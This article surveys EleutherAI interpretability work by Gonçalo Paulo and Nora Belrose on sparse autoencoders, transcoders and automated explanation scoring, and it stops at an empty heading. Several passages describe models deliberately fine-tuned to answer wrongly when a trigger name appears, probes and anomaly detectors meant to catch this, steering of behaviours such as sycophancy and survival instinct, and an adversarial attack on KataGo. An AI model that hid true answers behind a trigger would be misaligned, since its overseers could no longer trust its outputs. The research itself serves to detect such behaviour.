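# Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's joint interpretability research at EleutherAI

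## The two researchers, the EleutherAI program and who did what

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose are researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit institute that does open research on artificial intelligence. They work on interpretability, which aims to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. Between April 2024 and July 2025 they wrote at least six papers together. In the earliest, they tested existing tools on an unusual kind of language model. The other five deal with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal numbers into parts that people may be able to name. Two open-source packages support this work: sparsify, which trains the auxiliary networks, and Delphi, which uses a language model to describe their parts and score the descriptions.

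Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It incorporated as a non-profit in early 2023 and has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work alongside volunteers and outside collaborators. Its early products included the Pile, a large text corpus, and several language models that anyone could download. Pythia (2023), a family of models released with their intermediate checkpoints and training data, was more useful for interpretability. With the training data available, researchers can train an auxiliary network on the same text as the model, as Paulo and Belrose often do.

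As of December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists Belrose as Head of Interpretability and Paulo as a Member of Technical Staff on the interpretability team. The team's topics now include training dynamics, data attribution and the safety of open-weight models, but sparse autoencoders are not mentioned separately.

Paulo came to the field from physics. His CV on hello.cv, *Gonçalo Santos Paulo*, lists two physics degrees from the University of Lisbon and a doctorate in theoretical and applied mechanics from Sapienza University of Rome, with a thesis on how liquids enter water-repellent materials. He then stayed at Sapienza as a postdoc. Belrose had already co-written research on an attack against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. According to FAR.AI's page *Nora Belrose*, the attacking program won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing better Go.

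### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Part of each layer is a feedforward network, or MLP, which processes each token position separately, and its hidden units are the model's neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they are active in contexts that can differ widely. This is the usual reason for not interpreting a network in the most obvious way, by looking at the passages in which each neuron is active.

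Later work has challenged that premise. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. Neurons can still be polysemantic in the original sense of firing on unrelated inputs. One of theirs is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for John, the fourth Gospel writer, but in both cases it adds the name John. So a neuron with unrelated inputs may still be interpretable from its output. The joint papers all predate this work and start from the older view.

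A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the standard response to polysemantic neurons, is a network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer vector in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activation from the few nonzero entries. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Each hidden unit is called a latent. Because only a few latents can help describe any one token, researchers hope that each latent stands for a single concept, or feature. A typical SAE in the joint papers has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time.

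Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give an example from the smallest Pythia model they used, with 160 million parameters, in which one latent is active on percent signs. The explanation came from a two-step procedure called automated interpretability. First, Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model, received passages in which the latent was active and wrote the explanation "Percent symbols marking numerical values representing proportions or rates." Then the same model was asked to distinguish passages that activate the latent from passages that do not, using only that explanation. It scored 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. Percent signs are an easy case, and the average score for SAEs of this kind was 0.72.

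### The other strands of Belrose's program

Belrose has worked on several methods besides sparse autoencoders. Her Hugging Face profile lists her interest as "Building tools to read & control the minds of AI systems." The tuned lens (2023) converts each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, which shows how the final prediction develops across layers. LEACE (2023), a concept erasure method, edits activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a chosen attribute, such as gender. With Alex Mallen, Belrose built "quirky" models, which give wrong answers when a certain name appears in the prompt, and showed that simple classifiers could often recover the right answer from the activations. She has also worked on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for abnormal internal activity behind an output, even if the output itself looks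 normal. Her work with Alice Rigg (2025) replaces an MLP with a polynomial approximation, which is easier to analyse mathematically.

Paulo helped test the tuned lens, the quirky-model classifiers and an anomaly detector on RNNs in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), written with Marshall and Belrose. He is not an author of the original tuned lens or quirky-model papers, or of the LEACE and polynomial work.

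### The first joint paper: recurrent models

Nearly all large language models at the time were transformers. A transformer's attention mechanism relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a state of fixed size from one token to the next, so the computation grows only in proportion to length. Two recent RNN designs, Mamba and RWKV, performed roughly as well as transformers of equal size. Because future systems might use such designs, Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Belrose tested whether interpretability tools made for transformers would still work on them. They tried three tools, two of which, the tuned lens and the quirky-model classifiers, came from Belrose's earlier work.

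The third, contrastive activation addition, came from Nina Rimsky and colleagues (2023). It steers a model towards or away from a behaviour. The method starts from pairs of multiple-choice prompts in which one prompt ends with the answer that shows the behaviour *z* and the other ends with the opposite answer. At each layer, one averages the activations *h* at the answer letter over each group and subtracts:

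*v* = E[*h* | *z*] − E[*h* | not *z*]

During generation, one adds a multiple of *v* to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds its output to. A positive multiple should make the behaviour more likely and a negative one less likely.

Paulo and colleagues tested steering on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and survival instinct. They compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B. The largest shift in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Each figure comes from the layer where steering worked best. Sycophancy and refusal barely changed in either model. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more consistently across layers.

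The authors had expected RNNs to be easier to steer than transformers, because an RNN compresses everything it carries forward into its state. They therefore computed the same kind of difference vector for the state, and steering with it alone worked. In one demonstration, they subtracted the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French" and added half of the result once, just before RWKV's reply. RWKV then wrote a story in French about a dog. But steering the state and the activations together changed the behaviours only slightly more than steering one of them, perhaps because changing the activations already alters the state. So RNNs offer an extra place to intervene, but the measured effects don't support the idea that they are easier to steer.

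The tuned lens gave the cleanest result. Its predecessor, the logit lens, takes the activation at a middle layer and passes it directly through the model's final steps, a normalization and the matrix *W* that converts activations into scores for each possible next token:

LogitLens(*h*) = LayerNorm(*h*) *W*

The tuned lens first applies a learned linear map and offset, a separate pair for each layer, trained so that the resulting prediction matches that of the final layer:

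TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

The authors trained such lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3B, and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when predictions are better. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers. Because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out, a lens on an early layer mostly returns the input token. The authors suspect this is why Mamba's lenses had higher perplexity than those of the other models at the same relative depth.

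For the last test they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven yes-or-no tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained probes, which are linear classifiers that read activations, on easy questions with "Alice" and applied them to hard questions with "Bob". This setup imitates a real problem, since people can check a model's answers to easy questions and would like a truth detector that still works on questions they cannot check. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

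On Mamba, the probes averaged between 0.71 and 0.78, depending on the method, slightly above the results for BTLM. "Above 70%" is accurate as an average, but results varied widely by task. Nearly all the methods reached 0.97 or 0.98 on sentiment classification, while the probes were at chance on modular addition and squaring. They may have had little to find on modular addition, since the model's own answers to hard "Alice" questions scored only 0.59. The model's answers scored 0.77 on squaring, so the probes failed to detect something the model could do.

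The anomaly detector used the same probes. It combined their outputs from all layers, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the easy "Alice" cases, and measured how far each new case lay from that distribution. Depending on the probing method, the detector separated hard "Bob" cases from hard "Alice" cases with an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba, a little below the 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box" on RNNs. That seems right for the tuned lens, but it is generous for steering, which changed some behaviours only slightly even in the transformers. They also noted that they had not tried mechanistic methods, which aim to break down a model's computation rather than read or adjust its results. The later joint papers turned to that kind of work and returned to transformers.

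### Division of labour, funding and papers

Four of those later papers state who did what. Paulo ran most of the experiments and wrote or co-wrote the first drafts, while Belrose gave guidance and revised. The ideas came from both.

Belrose had the idea that transcoders might be a better architecture than SAEs, and she invented the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output. According to *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), Paulo trained most of the networks, ran the experiments and analyzed the data, then wrote the first draft with Stepan Shabalin. Paulo and Belrose jointly came up with the plan to replace part of a model with written explanations. According to *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), Paulo ran the experiments for that project, while Belrose trained the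 transcoders and suggested quantile normalization, which gives the predicted activations the same overall distribution as the real ones.

Paulo had the idea of studying how far an SAE depends on its random seed. He trained the SAEs and ran every experiment, and Belrose edited his draft extensively. Paulo also developed the scoring methods in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), and Belrose ran some of the experiments for that paper. In these tests, an evaluator sees five passages and must pick the one that does not activate the latent.

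Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, funded the work reported in these four papers, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing resources.

The table gives the month in which each paper first appeared and the conference that later accepted it. ML Anthology's page *Paulo, Gonçalo* lists the AAAI paper and the two ICLR papers. dblp's page *Gonçalo Paulo* lists the ICML paper, and has the transcoder and rewriting papers as preprints. The paper on recurrent models changed its title for AAAI to *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

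| First appeared | Paper | Other authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* | Thomas Marshall | AAAI 2025 |
| October 2024 | *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | Alex Mallen, Caden Juang | ICML 2025 |
| January 2025 | *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* | none | ICLR 2026 |
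| January 2025 | *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* | Stepan Shabalin | preprint |
| January 2025 | *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* | none | preprint |
| July 2025 | *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* | none | ICLR 2026 |

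## Training sparse autoencoders and transcoders with the sparsify library

Paulo and Belrose train their sparse coders (SAEs and transcoders) with sparsify. EleutherAI created the repository in May 2024, according to ecosyste.ms (2024), an index of open-source software. Its original name, sae, still appears in older model cards such as EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, which describes a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The package first appeared as eai-sparsify in April 2025. Version 1.3.0 followed on 17 November 2025, according to piwheels' *eai-sparsify* (2025), and was still the latest release in May 2026.

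### How the library trains an SAE

The library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, describes how to train an SAE. The user picks a language model and, optionally, a text dataset from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Sparsify runs batches of text through the model without changing its weights, collects the activations at each chosen layer and passes them to an SAE. It adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, then discards the activations before the next batch. By default it trains on activations from the residual stream, but the user can choose other places, such as the output of an attention module.

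Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the recipe that sparsify roughly follows. For an activation *x*, their SAE computes

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

The encoder matrix *W*₁ has one row per latent, and the decoder matrix *W*₂ has one column per latent. The SAE subtracts the offset *b* before encoding and adds it back after decoding. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so *x̂* is the sum of *k* decoder columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the offset. The training loss is just the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

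Earlier SAEs used ReLU, which only sets negative values to zero, and needed an extra term to keep most latents inactive:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

Here ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, but the number isn't known before training. A researcher who wants 32 active latents per token has to train with several values of λ to find the right one, whereas with TopK they set *k* to 32. The penalty also grows with the size of the active latents, so, unlike TopK, it pushes their values towards zero and distorts the reconstruction.

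Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. EleutherAI therefore has no plans to support the L1 penalty (the λ term). That seems reasonable, but TopK has drawbacks too. It uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a rare technical term. Many latents can also go "dead", meaning that they stop activating. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error. Paulo and Belrose later found that TopK SAEs depend more on the random seed than ReLU SAEs do.

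### Recomputing activations instead of storing them

Sparsify never saves activations to disk, where they would take up far more space than the text. In a joint post of August 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, EleutherAI and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave a figure of more than 130 terabytes for the activations of one billion tokens from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) needed about 20 terabytes for 300 million tokens from a model of that size, or 4 terabytes after compression. At those rates, activations for the 8 billion tokens that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used in their transcoder comparison would take up between half a petabyte and a petabyte without compression.

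Because sparsify does not save activations, each new setting requires running the text through the language model again. Trying ten values of *k* one after another means computing the same activations ten times. Draye and colleagues found that saving activations is slower at first but faster overall once training reuses them enough times. Sparsify is therefore better suited to one long run on a lot of text than to a search over many settings.

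Unlike SAELens, another training library, sparsify has no option to cache activations on disk. In May 2026, adding one was still on the developers' to-do list. EleutherAI's own comparison somewhat overstates the difference. It describes SAELens as caching activations on disk, but Draye and colleagues cite SAELens as an example of computing them during training.

For large models, sparsify can assign the SAEs for different layers to different GPUs. EleutherAI gives a command that trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, using at most 48 gigabytes of memory on each. The command saves memory partly by loading the language model at 8-bit precision.

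### Transcoders and skip transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes what the MLP produced, but tracing that output back to the input still requires going through the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, pointed out that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They used transcoders to avoid this problem. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP while using only a few latents at a time. If a researcher also holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents in different layers becomes linear, and the researcher can calculate how much one contributes to the other.

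Sparsify trains transcoders when the user adds the option `--transcode`. The skip transcoder, Belrose's variant, computes

*f*(*x*) = *W*₂ TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *W*ₛₖᵢₚ*x* + *b*₂

where *x* is now the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output. Each row of *W*₁ picks out the input pattern that activates one latent, and *b*₁ shifts the latents' values before TopK selects the largest *k*. Each column of *W*₂ is the vector that a latent adds to the output when active. The constant *b*₂ is the same for every token. The remaining term, *W*ₛₖᵢₚ*x*, is the skip path. It covers whatever part of the MLP's behaviour is simply linear, which a plain transcoder has to approximate with its *k* latents. The skip path is also cheap. On Pythia 160M, where activations have 768 entries, it adds about 1% to the weights of a transcoder with 32,768 latents.

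Both *W*₂ and *W*ₛₖᵢₚ start at zero, and *b*₂ starts at the average MLP output. The skip transcoder therefore initially predicts that average for every token, which is the best constant prediction under squared error. Random starting values would add noise that training would have to remove. The model can still learn from this starting point because *W*₁ is not zero, which gives the latents values and lets the first update change *W*₂. Once *W*₂ is no longer zero, updates change *W*₁ too.

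### The January 2025 comparison

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained all three kinds of sparse coder on the MLPs of Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens. They measured interpretability with the fuzzing score, which shows how well a language model can use a latent's explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate it. The scores come from samples of about 500 latents. To measure fidelity, they put the sparse coder's output in place of the MLP's and recorded how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose. The results for *k* = 32 were:

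| Sparse coder | Fuzzing score (%) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP output | 74.6 | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4 | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 0.73% |

They concluded that interpretability researchers should move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders. The table supports this, but the improvements in interpretability and loss have different causes. Replacing the SAE with a plain transcoder accounts for 10.8 of the 11.8 points gained in interpretability. The plain transcoder is slightly less faithful than the SAE, which is unsurprising because an SAE receives the activation it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to predict it from the MLP's input. The lower loss comes entirely from the skip connection.

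The authors did not interpret the skip path, but suggested that later work might analyse it with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a ranked list of input and output directions. Even a perfect explanation of every latent would therefore leave part of the skip transcoder's output unexplained. That part comes from a single fixed matrix, which is much easier to study than an MLP, but the 0.73% figure does not measure the fidelity of the interpretable latents alone.

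The team also trained SAEs and skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They did not train plain transcoders on these models, so the effect of the skip path cannot be separated from the effect of predicting the output. Transcoders did not reduce feature absorption, a known fault of SAEs in which a general latent stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" if "short" has its own latent.

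### Evidence from outside the group's own pipeline

The fuzzing scores come from EleutherAI's own explanation and scoring pipeline, but a later test doesn't use explanations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight are active for any token. Most of these neurons are easy to interpret, and the vector each one adds to the output is known. The researchers trained an SAE and a plain transcoder on one of the MLPs, each with 8,192 latents and *k* = 8, and looked for the latent closest to each real neuron. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. The ranking was the same for two other values of *k* and two other kinds of sparse coder.

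This is good evidence that transcoders can find a model's real units when its MLPs have sparse units. But the test favours transcoders, because this model's MLPs, unlike ordinary ones, have almost exactly the form of a transcoder. That probably also explains why the plain transcoder had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error here, although it did worse than the SAE on Pythia.

A transcoder can also match an MLP's outputs without showing how the model organises its information. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of addition. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The transcoders' latents instead resembled entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of numbers, and did not recover this structure.

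### Transcoders in circuit tracing

The main use of transcoders since 2025 has been circuit tracing, a method for working out how a model arrived at a particular prediction. It produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely next tokens, and "error" nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The edges show how strongly one node directly affects another. Anthropic built its version on cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones.

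Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for this method. They chose transcoders over SAEs because the edges are more accurate. In one demonstration, they prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed latents for Texas between the question and the answer. When they suppressed these latents and strengthened ones for California, the model's top answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Their paper mentions sparsify as a training library, but none of the ready-made transcoders it lists has a skip path.

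It is less clear whether the skip path helps circuit tracing. Lindsey and colleagues, including Paulo and Shabalin, tested it on GPT-2 with 260 prompts, using a replacement score that measures the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones, but their replacement scores were generally no better and often worse. The researchers suspect that the skip path carries errors forward from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip path gave a net advantage, though cross-layer transcoders still did better.

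In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse coders for its Gemma 3 models, and reached a more favourable verdict on skip paths. The collection includes transcoders with and without skip paths for every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that skip paths improved reconstruction and that graphs built with them needed fewer latents to account for the same share of influence. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls skip paths "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit analysis. The published comparison of graphs covers only one prompt, so it is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result. Still, skip paths helped on both of the newer models, and GPT-2 may be the exception. For steering a model or finding latents linked to a behaviour, Google DeepMind recommends SAEs on the residual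 stream, which the January 2025 advice did not cover.

Transcoders have since spread beyond text prediction. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to a Gemma 3 model that processes images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to image generators. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses them to trace how AI agents use stored information. Skip paths are not standard in this newer work. For instance, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses plain ReLU transcoders for the Qwen 3 models, with 163,840 latents per layer. EleutherAI has itself moved towards cross-layer transcoders, with a version of sparsify that trains them with TopK and a library called Attribute that builds graphs from them.

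## Writing and scoring explanations of latents automatically

A single sparse coder can have more than 100,000 latents, too many for people to examine one by one. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues presented Delphi, a library that automates the work. Delphi began as sae-auto-interp, which Caden Juang, Paulo, Jacob Drori and Belrose introduced on the EleutherAI blog in July 2024. Juang wrote most of the code and devised the methods. Paulo ran the experiments on explaining and scoring, Drori designed many of the prompts, and Belrose supervised.

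### From activations to an explanation

Latent 209 in an SAE for layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B is active on words such as "buffer". To explain it, Delphi first runs the model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each latent is active. This sample is too small for the rarest latents. In the Gemma SAEs with 131,000 latents, about 15% never activated, and another 15% activated at most 200 times.

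Delphi then selects 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent is active. It marks the active tokens, lists their activation values after each passage, and asks Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern briefly. For latent 209, Llama's explanation mentioned "concepts of spatial or temporal separation (buffers, zones, or cushions)" as well as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". A language model using this explanation to judge new passages was right 95% of the time on the fuzzing test and 93% on the detection test, where guessing would give 50%.

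The result depends on which passages the explainer sees. When Llama saw only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote only about buffers, and accuracy fell to 80% and 74%. By contrast, for a food latent, the strongest passages led to a clear explanation with 89% accuracy on both tests, while a random sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that did little better than guessing. Across more than 500 latents, random sampling raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76. The gain is small because explanations based on the strongest activations rule out inactive passages well but miss many of the weaker activations.

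### Explanations as classifiers

The older way to score an explanation is simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. A language model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the neuron or latent will activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Paulo and colleagues thought it more important to predict whether a latent is active than how strongly. Most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so predicting zero when a latent is off and its average value when it is on would account for most of the variation. They therefore treat an explanation as a yes/no classifier, which should let a reader tell which passages activate the latent and which do not.

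The July 2024 post uses a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to show how an explanation can be too broad or too narrow. The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad. Its recall is high because it covers every activating passage, but its precision is low because it also covers "bus stop". The explanation "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". Simulation is poor at catching the overly broad explanation, since a model that marks every "stop" as active can still get a high correlation.

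Testing on random inactive passages only partly solves this, because few of them contain "stop". The EleutherAI team therefore made the test harder by taking the inactive passages from the ten latents most similar to the one being explained. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages, fell from over 80% to about chance. Similar latents are often active in the same passages, and the team did not remove this overlap, which may explain some of the drop. Still, a high score against random text is weak evidence that an explanation is precise.

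### The scores and what they cost

Delphi's paper proposes five scores, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer reads an explanation and five passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The two scores can differ widely for the same explanation. For example, one explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb.

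Surprisal scoring measures whether an explanation helps a language model predict the passage. For a passage *x* and an explanation *z*, the value of the explanation is

log *p*(*x* | *z*) − log *p*(*x* | *z*₀)

where *z*₀ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences." This value should be higher for passages that activate the latent, and the score is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart. Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the query and the passages into vectors, and the score is again an AUROC, this time based on how similar each passage is to the query. The fifth score, intervention, concerns a latent's effect on the model's output.

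To check the scores, people rated 81 explanations against about 700 passages, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with these ratings and the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each. The costs are for Llama 70B, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
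|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which providers of the best closed models do not supply. This makes fuzzing cheaper than simulation. Fuzzing is also at least as close to human judgment, although with 81 explanations the difference between 0.69 and 0.60 could be noise. The authors recommend using fuzzing and detection together.

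Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a flaw in how the fuzzing passages are built. By default, Delphi marks the 25th token in every inactive passage but in only 4.3% of active ones. A rule that answers "yes" unless that token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.978 without using the explanation. For each latent, ten of the 50 test passages had also been shown to the explainer. Chen found a similar flaw on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, which runs a modified copy of sae-auto-interp. A simple rule scored 0.979 there, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring, though Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code.

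This does not show that the language models exploited the flaw. In the few Neuronpedia passages where the rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. Paulo and colleagues' baseline also suggests that they did not rely on the marks, because randomly chosen explanations had a median fuzzing score of 0.51, whereas a scorer that relied on the marks would beat chance with any explanation. Chen also did not show that the flaw changes which latents rank highest. The flaw is easy to fix by placing the marks in inactive passages in the same pattern as in active ones, and Chen recommends reporting how well the best rule of this kind does beside every score.

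### High scores on random models

SAEs look much better than neurons by these measures. The median fuzzing score was 0.81 for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 for the model's neurons, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. An SAE with random weights also scored 0.55, so the scores can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one.

These scores are a much poorer guide to whether the language model itself has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used code based on sparsify and Delphi to train SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar to those for SAEs on the trained models. The gap was clearer for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and narrower for the largest (6.9 billion). In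 a control where each token received a new random vector at each appearance, scores fell to near chance.

That control suggests why the random models scored so well. A model with random weights still starts from the same vector whenever a given token appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token, and such a latent is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the trained models had more abstract latents, but the average fuzzing score didn't reveal them. A high average score therefore cannot by itself show that an SAE has found something the model learned, though the researchers do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

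*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values had automated interpretability scores almost as high as those of fully trained SAEs. Unlike Paulo and colleagues' random SAE, these SAEs were partly trained, which is apparently enough to get latents that are easy to describe.

Explanations with high scores can also fail on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether latents activate on newly generated passages similar to ones that activated them before. Eight latents with interpretability scores above 0.9 did not activate on any of the new passages, although the way the passages began may explain this for three of them. The July 2024 post had described a similar test, in which a model wrote ten passages from each explanation. For many explanations, none of the passages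 activated the latent.

### Latents that are easier to explain by their effects

Some latents are hard to explain from the passages that activate them. One in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, but increasing its activation made the model write words related to reputation. The latent activated in contexts where such words were likely to come next, and describing all of those contexts is harder than describing the output.

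For latents like this, Paulo and colleagues showed an explainer the tokens whose probability rose most when they activated the latent artificially. They then used intervention scoring to measure how much easier it is to guess the explanation *z* from text written under the intervention than from ordinary text:

*S* = E[log *p*(*z* | text with the intervention)] − E[log *p*(*z* | ordinary text)]

A very strong intervention could score highly just by making the model repeat one word, so the researchers compared interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shifted the model's next-token probabilities. Intervention scores were higher for trained SAEs than for random ones, and slightly higher, on average, for latents with low fuzzing scores. Some latents that look uninterpretable on the usual tests are therefore easy to explain by their effect on the model's output.

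Detection and fuzzing don't give higher scores to explanations of this kind. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, checked Delphi's explanations of 50 latents from Gemma 2 2B by hand and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven of the 19 described the inputs of latents that were better understood by their output, and another seven were too broad or too narrow. They then built an agent that could write test passages, steer the model and revise its explanations. On 27 latents, the agent's explanations averaged 82% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, compared with 84% for Delphi's.

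Human interpretability researchers scored lower, at 68%, although they could run similar tests. For one latent, their explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and got a detection score of 59%. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", got 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that many latents have no clean one-sentence explanation, which limits the scores. The scorer may also be bad at applying careful qualifications. Paulo and colleagues had earlier found, however, that human explanations scored about as well as Llama's.

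Other agents appear to do better. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compared an initial explanation with up to four revisions, using seven measures, three of them adapted from Delphi's paper. A revision came first for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the language model. This comparison can be misleading, because with four revisions and one original, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The paper's examples are more persuasive. In one, the agent found that a latent labelled as being about technology and troubleshooting was active on informal French.

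*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that must explain a latent's effects as well as its inputs, with a separate pass mark for each. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use neither passages nor explainer models. They apply the logit lens to a latent's decoder vector, which shows the tokens the latent promotes. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of latents promoted a coherent group of tokens. Switching off such a latent changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparison latent did in at least 88% of pairs. The method takes little compute and researchers can test its predictions, but it leaves most latents without a description.

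### Intruder detection

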